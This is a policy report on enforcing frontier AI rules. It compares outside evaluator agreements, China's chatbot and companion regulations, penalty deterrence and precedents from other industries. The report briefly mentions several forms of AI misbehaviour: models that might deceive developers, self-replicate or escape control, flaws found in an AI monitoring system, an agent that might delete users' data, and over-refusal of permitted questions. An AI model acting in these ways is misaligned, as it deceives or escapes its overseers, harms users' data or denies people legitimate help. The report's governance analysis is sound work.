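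As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

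The companies' fear and the evaluators' objection are both reasonable, because how a company trained a model may be its most valuable secret and also the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

The terms vary widely. The table draws on two Reuters articles, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and on a post by the AI commentator thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

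| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July–August pilot)** | One researcher each, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal that it had |
| **METR at Anthropic (announced in October)** | Six staff, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
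| **SecureBio at Anthropic (announced in October)** | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI (agreed in November)** | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Transluce at OpenAI (agreed in November)** | Six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

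METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators are much narrower than Altman's pledge. As thezvi points out, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangements would make it easy to hide problems. OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase.

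According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator, will pay it directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it. Accenture might assess Claude fairly, but a harsh report could damage a partnership that helps Accenture sell Claude to its clients.

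### Expertise, speed and dependence

The case for private verification is strongest where governments lack staff. METR pays technical staff far more than the EU's AI Office does, and a private organisation can hire without waiting for a budget vote. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, which leaves little time for an official inquiry. METR had people working inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's pledge, while Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

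Private evaluators can also criticize the companies that invite them. Early in 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review its argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

However, an evaluator's independence depends on its agreement with each developer. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers can see the critical reports that companies allowed, but they cannot tell whether companies blocked others or whether evaluators left out criticisms because they wanted to be invited back.

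Evaluators and developers' employees are often close, too. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that they share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's November evaluators, reportedly turned down an offer when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Many people with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer or could earn far more at one, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave few evaluators.

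### What made auditors honest in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

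The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories. For two years, they moved about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a system that assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then returned unannounced to some of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

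Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

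The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest effect, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The economists introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

The incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors also exists in AI. It may be stronger there, because an auditor that specialises in frontier models has only a few possible clients and could lose much of its work by offending one, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others. Non-profits such as METR are less exposed if they use their own funding, but they still need the developer to grant them access.

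Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI models than for smoke. An engineer can measure smoke again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has such an instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, and two competent, honest teams could reach different answers. The Illinois question, whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, is easier to check twice because a second auditor could read the same records.

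Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors. An AI evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work, and reassigning it every year would waste much of that knowledge. A state could compromise by assigning evaluators for several years at a time and having a different team re-examine a sample of their work.

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose independent administrator would choose the evaluators and set money aside for retesting. Illinois could adopt something similar before its audits begin in 2028. Otherwise, developers will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

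Honest reports would also need to have consequences. Factories in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could close them. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that rule, if an auditor proved that a developer had skipped half its safety tests, federal officials still could not act unless an evaluation also found such a risk.

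## Does China's government bind its AI companies more firmly?

American companies fought AI rules in 2026 with campaign money, lobbyists and lawsuits. Chinese companies cannot fund election candidates and have little hope of getting a court to strike down a national regulation. If open lobbying is the main thing weakening AI rules, China's government should find it easier to bind its companies.

China's government binds its AI companies more firmly on what chatbots tell the public. But the companies have won large concessions, and the government requires little of them on catastrophic risk.

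### Approval before release

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could do the same have also needed a security assessment before launch. This requirement could cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

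To register a model, a provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. This is officially registration, but it works much like a licence. Baidu, a search company, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after it was approved. Several competitors opened theirs the same day, which suggests they had been waiting for the regulator. Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to wait for such approval.

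The details come from TC260, a standards committee that answers to the CAC. Its 2024 test required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail.

TC260 has also avoided the delays that affected Europe's standards. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the standard that explains how to apply the labels. Coordination is easier when the same agency writes the regulation and directs the committee. Companies still have some influence because they help draft Chinese standards too.

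Officials also give instructions without making a rule. They can summon a company's managers for an "interview" and tell them what to fix. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. A national cybersecurity centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

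### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July.

| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| **Models not offered to the public** | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| **Training data** | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
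| **Security assessment** | All services for the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| **After a prohibited output** | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it; no fixed deadline for retraining |
| **Fines** | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if no other law set a penalty | None specific to these rules |

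The original duty on training data was close to impossible to meet, since nobody can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages. *China’s censors back down on generative AI* (2023), from the German research institute MERICS, concluded that the CAC "had to back down".

It is less clear who made the CAC change the draft. Chinese legal scholars criticised it in public, and companies could send in comments, but the CAC did not publish them. The best clue is that the CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in signing the final text, including the state planning commission and the ministries responsible for science and industry. These agencies have a stronger interest in economic growth than the CAC. They may have passed on companies' complaints or had the same worries, because China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

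Companies can also shape how officials think about a technology. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists "corporate thought leadership" among the influences on China's early rules. Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfake", and the 2022 regulation used the term. More recently, DeepSeek and Alibaba employees helped write an article in *Science* arguing that China's framework had created an environment friendly to innovation and openness.

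### Swings or gradual adjustment?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulation swings between leniency and crackdown. Regulators look to the top leadership for direction, so they go easy on an industry the leaders are promoting. Problems build up until the leaders notice, and then agencies compete to show how tough they are. When the crackdown starts to damage the economy, the leaders signal that it has gone far enough.

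Her main example is the internet industry. After years of light regulation, officials stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the following April, and by 2022 they were trying to reassure investors.

Zhang thinks AI is in the lenient phase. The state regulates AI companies but also invests in them, supplies them and buys from them, which gives it reasons not to scrutinize them too closely. According to a University of Cologne summary of her paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, it could be too late to reverse the harm by the time top policymakers see its full extent.

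Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, finds instead that the central government restricts and promotes AI at the same time, while local governments mostly promote it. Sheehan's earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) also describes more gradual change. It traces individual requirements to academics, bureaucrats and journalists, so a new rule does not necessarily mean that the leadership has changed its mind.

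The 2023 concessions fit all three accounts. The rules on AI companions, issued in 2026, fit Ma and Sheehan better, because the government tightened control of one product while still promoting the industry. But the internet crackdown came after more than a decade of growth, so a few years without a similar crackdown on AI do not refute Zhang.

### The rules on AI companions

In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. It was worried about addiction, suicide and damage to real relationships. The final rules came out in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July.

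The CAC again narrowed its draft, which covered any "emotional interaction" and could have included nearly every chatbot. The final version covers only sustained emotional interaction and exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve it. The draft also required a human to take over a conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must now intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

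The most expensive proposal would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Most companies used conversations by default and let people opt out. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would soften or remove this duty. Latham & Watkins reads the final text as requiring separate consent only for sensitive personal information. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes a broader duty and warns that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. The difference may matter less for companion apps, since people often share sensitive information with a virtual partner, such as details of their health or sex lives.

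The CAC did not give way on everything. The draft would have let children use emotional companions with a guardian's permission, but the final rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18.

The large companies responded before the rules took effect. ByteDance told users of its Doubao chatbot that it would switch off customised agents on 15 July. Alibaba planned to withdraw Qwen's humanlike agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent had already done the same in June, and that Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users.

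ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments". Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an internet commentator who suggested that the companies were also cutting a business with limited commercial prospects. Those prospects may be part of the reason, but they do not explain why three competitors withdrew similar features within weeks of one another, just before the deadline.

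The companies seem to have removed more than they had to. Their agents included tutors and assistants for particular tasks, many of which the rules would have exempted. Checking every user-created character may have cost more than closing the whole feature. ByteDance still offered companions in a separate app, and its notice sent users there, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

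The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is too small to explain this caution. But officials can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, and for a company with hundreds of millions of users, a short suspension would cost far more than the fine. App stores also have to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment and filings before they list it.

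### Foreign chips and domestic clouds

Chinese officials have used informal instructions to discourage companies from buying American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and the government did not publish the instructions.

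Companies appear to have followed them at least partly. As of May 2026, none of the chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. Chinese pressure is one likely reason, although American conditions on the sales may also have deterred buyers.

Companies still needed American chips, however. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. Other companies apparently rented American chips in South-East Asia, where an instruction about domestic purchases had less effect. The government could stop companies from ordering American chips more easily than it could make Chinese chips work as well.

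The state has a stronger hold over cloud providers inside China. It owns three of them, the telecoms companies China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. Private providers such as Alibaba need government licences, and foreign ones such as AWS and Microsoft must operate through Chinese partners. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give the police technical support.

Even so, Alibaba's cloud business did not always put the government first. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry complained that the company had not told it promptly, and for six months suspended a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Chinese officials could probably order a cloud provider to monitor or stop a large training run, but there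 seems to be no public example, and a private order might never become known.

### Catastrophic risk

China's rules are much weaker on the dangers that the California, New York and Illinois laws address. Officials recognise these dangers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated that September, warns about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but the framework is not binding.

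TC260 came closer to a practical requirement in an early draft from February 2024, when it told developers to pay attention to the risk that models might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The standard published in April 2025 has 31 risk categories, covering areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes adding tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment that companies already have to pass. This would not require a new regulator or approval process.

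For now, the government relies mostly on voluntary promises. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. But a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of thirteen developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the findings.

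Officials may have seen those findings, or asked for the tests. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government does not publish most of its dealings with developers. Nor do outsiders know how many models the CAC has rejected or what changes it demanded before approving others. If a company removed a dangerous capability after a phone call from officials, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that never had the problem.

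The lack of open lobbying therefore explains little of the difference between China and the West. Officials softened the drafts of April 2023 and December 2025, either because of companies' influence or for other reasons, and companies benefited either way. China needs its AI companies to compete with American ones, which gives them structural power even if they do not lobby. The government has been firmest where its priorities are clearest, above all on control of information.

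China's content rules pass all five tests of a binding rule: companies have legal duties, officials can inspect a service before release, they can withhold approval, the threat is credible, and companies have delayed or withdrawn products. American states and the EU have weaker control over releases. On catastrophic risk, China mostly lacks the legal duties that the first test requires. The EU and three American states have created such duties but have yet to show that they can enforce them. China may be exerting more pressure in private, but outsiders cannot count that as evidence.

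## What makes powerful companies comply in other industries?

American and European laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether enforcing them will change what developers do. Governments have regulated chemical plants, aircraft makers, nuclear power stations and social networks for much longer, and researchers have had time to measure some of the results.

### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually start from a condition that Gary Becker set out in 1968. A rule deters a company that cares only about money if

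*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the state catches and punishes the company, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a violation, in about eight minutes. It takes in the $3 million that New York and Illinois can impose for a repeat violation in about 24 minutes, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover in about eleven days.

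Suppose Halden, the invented developer in Norland, has revenue at that rate. It would gain $20 million, less than three hours of revenue, by skipping a set of safety tests and releasing a model early. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be for Halden to do better by running the tests.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **California, one violation** | $1 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
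| **New York or Illinois, one repeat violation** | $3 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed), one violation lasting 60 days** | $60 million | 33% |
| **EU, if Halden's revenue was $10 billion the year before** | $300 million | 7% |
| **EU, if Halden's revenue was $65 billion the year before** | $1.95 billion | 1% |

The two EU figures differ because the Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's turnover, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If Halden's revenue was $10 billion last year, the largest possible fine is less than two days of its current revenue.

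Even a 7% chance of punishment requires officials to discover the skipped tests, bring a case and win it. The overall chance is 7% if they have a 20% chance of discovering the skipped tests, a 50% chance of then bringing a case and a 70% chance of winning it. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum penalty. If Halden expected to pay $30 million rather than the maximum $300 million, the chance of punishment would have to be 67%.

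State penalties could add up if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation, though California's fines would outweigh Halden's gain only if there were more than twenty violations. The gain could also be much larger than $20 million. A developer racing a rival to win a few huge customers might gain $500 million, and then even a guaranteed fine of $300 million would not stop it.

The formula leaves out costs that may matter more than fines. Customers may leave after a safety failure, people the company harmed can sue it, and it can lose access to a market. If Halden had to stop all sales for eleven days, the lost revenue would equal the largest fine the EU could impose on it. Managers also have their own standards, and some would run the tests even if nobody could punish them for skipping them.

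Most of these pressures still depend on somebody finding out what a company has done. A customer cannot leave over skipped tests it never hears about. Fear of lawsuits can even discourage testing, because a company that investigates a danger creates documents that a victim's lawyers could later use against it.

### Escalating sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and punish only companies that do not respond. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the bottom, in advice or a warning. A company that keeps resisting faces a fine, then prosecution, and finally the loss of its licence. If it starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again.

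They reasoned that punishing companies that are willing to comply makes them resentful and secretive, but that unwilling companies will cheat a regulator who only persuades. Persuasion works better when a company knows the regulator can turn to much harsher measures.

The EU's powers over model providers come closest to this design, since they range from requesting documents to imposing a large fine. The strongest penalty under California's SB 53 is a small fine. In June 2026, the US executive started near the top of the pyramid by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two models.

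Starting with warnings and escalating to harsher sanctions has two weaknesses for frontier AI. It assumes that the regulator will get a second chance, but a dangerous model could cause a disaster before the regulator issues its first warning. The regulator must also be willing to use its strongest sanction, and developers may doubt that it is, because they know how much Europe depends on their models.

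### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. SB 53 is similar, except that California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks.

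King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement.

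The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so without the comparison, the association could have credited Responsible Care with its members' large reductions.

The later study *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

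King and Lenox suggest that membership could make a company worse because it acts as a kind of insurance. A member can tell critics that it follows the accepted code, so it faces less pressure to improve. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the industry created its self-regulatory body. The White House Accord could relieve pressure on AI developers in the same way, whether or not it changes what they do.

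The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. This is possibly because a certifier can confirm that a company has the right procedures without checking how much it pollutes. Illinois's audits of AI developers will have a similar limit.

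Some of the evidence is positive. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, made accidents less likely. Companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which wreck their plants and make the news, than to cut routine emissions that mostly affect the neighbours. AI developers might likewise work hard to prevent embarrassing security breaches while neglecting dangers that their customers would never notice.

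### Being watched

Companies seem to keep their promises better when regulators are watching. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

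Explicit threats backfired. Companies were more likely to keep commitments they had made without one. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter "more than their shaking fists". This seems to conflict with Andrew King's conclusion, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective self-regulation programmes depend on outside pressure or the threat of regulation.

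The two findings are compatible if the threat that helps is a general one. Knowing that officials inspect everybody gives a company a lasting reason to comply, while a company that makes a promise to escape one particular penalty may lose interest once that penalty is gone. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that committed to police themselves. Among these facilities, incidents that released toxic pollution became rarer at those with clean records, but there was no evidence of this improvement at those with worse records. The European Commission offers a similar reward for signing the Code of Practice when it suggests that developers who did not sign may receive more requests for information. This saves staff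 time, but it is wise only if signatories need less scrutiny than other developers.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA cannot examine every part itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

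Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know. The company had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

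The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion, roughly 80 times the $243.6 million criminal fine in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. But the FAA grounded the plane only after people had died. It could have refused to certify the MAX in the first place, but it didn't have enough independent expertise to recognise the problem. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

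An AI regulator would be in a weaker position than the FAA. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of crash investigations and detailed design rules. Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX took about five years, while frontier developers release new models every couple of months. The FAA can also recruit from airlines, the armed forces and other manufacturers, whereas many of the people who understand frontier models work for the few companies that build them.

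Kalkar and colleagues suggest independent proficiency tests for AI evaluators, like those that forensic laboratories use to check their analysts. Such tests would help a regulator identify competent evaluators, but the regulator would still have to find and train enough people who could pass.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and report privately to its managers. The operators had a strong common interest in safety because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

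Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study King and Lenox discuss, concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence comes from a single industry with no comparison group. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO may not account for all of the reduction.

INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. An operator still has to pay for a reactor it isn't allowed to run, so the commission's power to withdraw permission gave managers a good reason to listen to INPO's private criticism.

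Peer inspection might help with the shortage of AI expertise because it would use developers' own engineers. Frontier developers are also few, as nuclear operators were, which makes it easier to know who is cutting corners. But King and Lenox point out that regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete fiercely, and neither would want the other's engineers to study how it trains its models. Antitrust law can also limit how far competitors may punish one another.

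American AI developers face no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since they need no licence and the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. AI models also change faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors who return after two years see largely the same machine, whereas a developer may have replaced its main model several times by then.

### Data protection and the large platforms

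The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act's 3%, and regulators can also order a company to stop using personal data. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads the case. This put Ireland's authority in charge of cases against Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, which bring the country jobs and tax revenue.

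On the day the GDPR took effect, the campaign group noyb complained that Meta was forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed fairly small fines for other violations. Regulators from other countries overruled it, and in January 2023 Ireland announced fines of €390 million. The case had taken more than four and a half years, long enough for a developer releasing a model every two months to release about 27.

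Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, after other regulators insisted on a fine. The dispute began with a complaint in 2013. The fine was about 1% of Meta's 2022 revenue, or about four days' worth.

Italy's regulator acted much faster against OpenAI. At the end of March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so Italy did not have to wait for another country's regulator to lead the case.

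A temporary order needs less proof than a large fine, which partly explains the difference in speed. But Ireland's data protection regulator had urgent powers too. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok chatbot, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. The GDPR gave regulators strong powers from the beginning, but how quickly companies changed depended heavily on whether regulators were willing to use them.

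Under the AI Act, the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, which avoids the problem of a single country protecting its local employers. But the Commission has to consider relations with Washington. In the United States, a regulator's willingness to act can change with the president. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the current administration has halted, dropped or withdrawn hundreds of enforcement cases over alleged corporate wrongdoing. A company that expects officials to drop its case can treat *p* as close to zero, however large the statutory fine.
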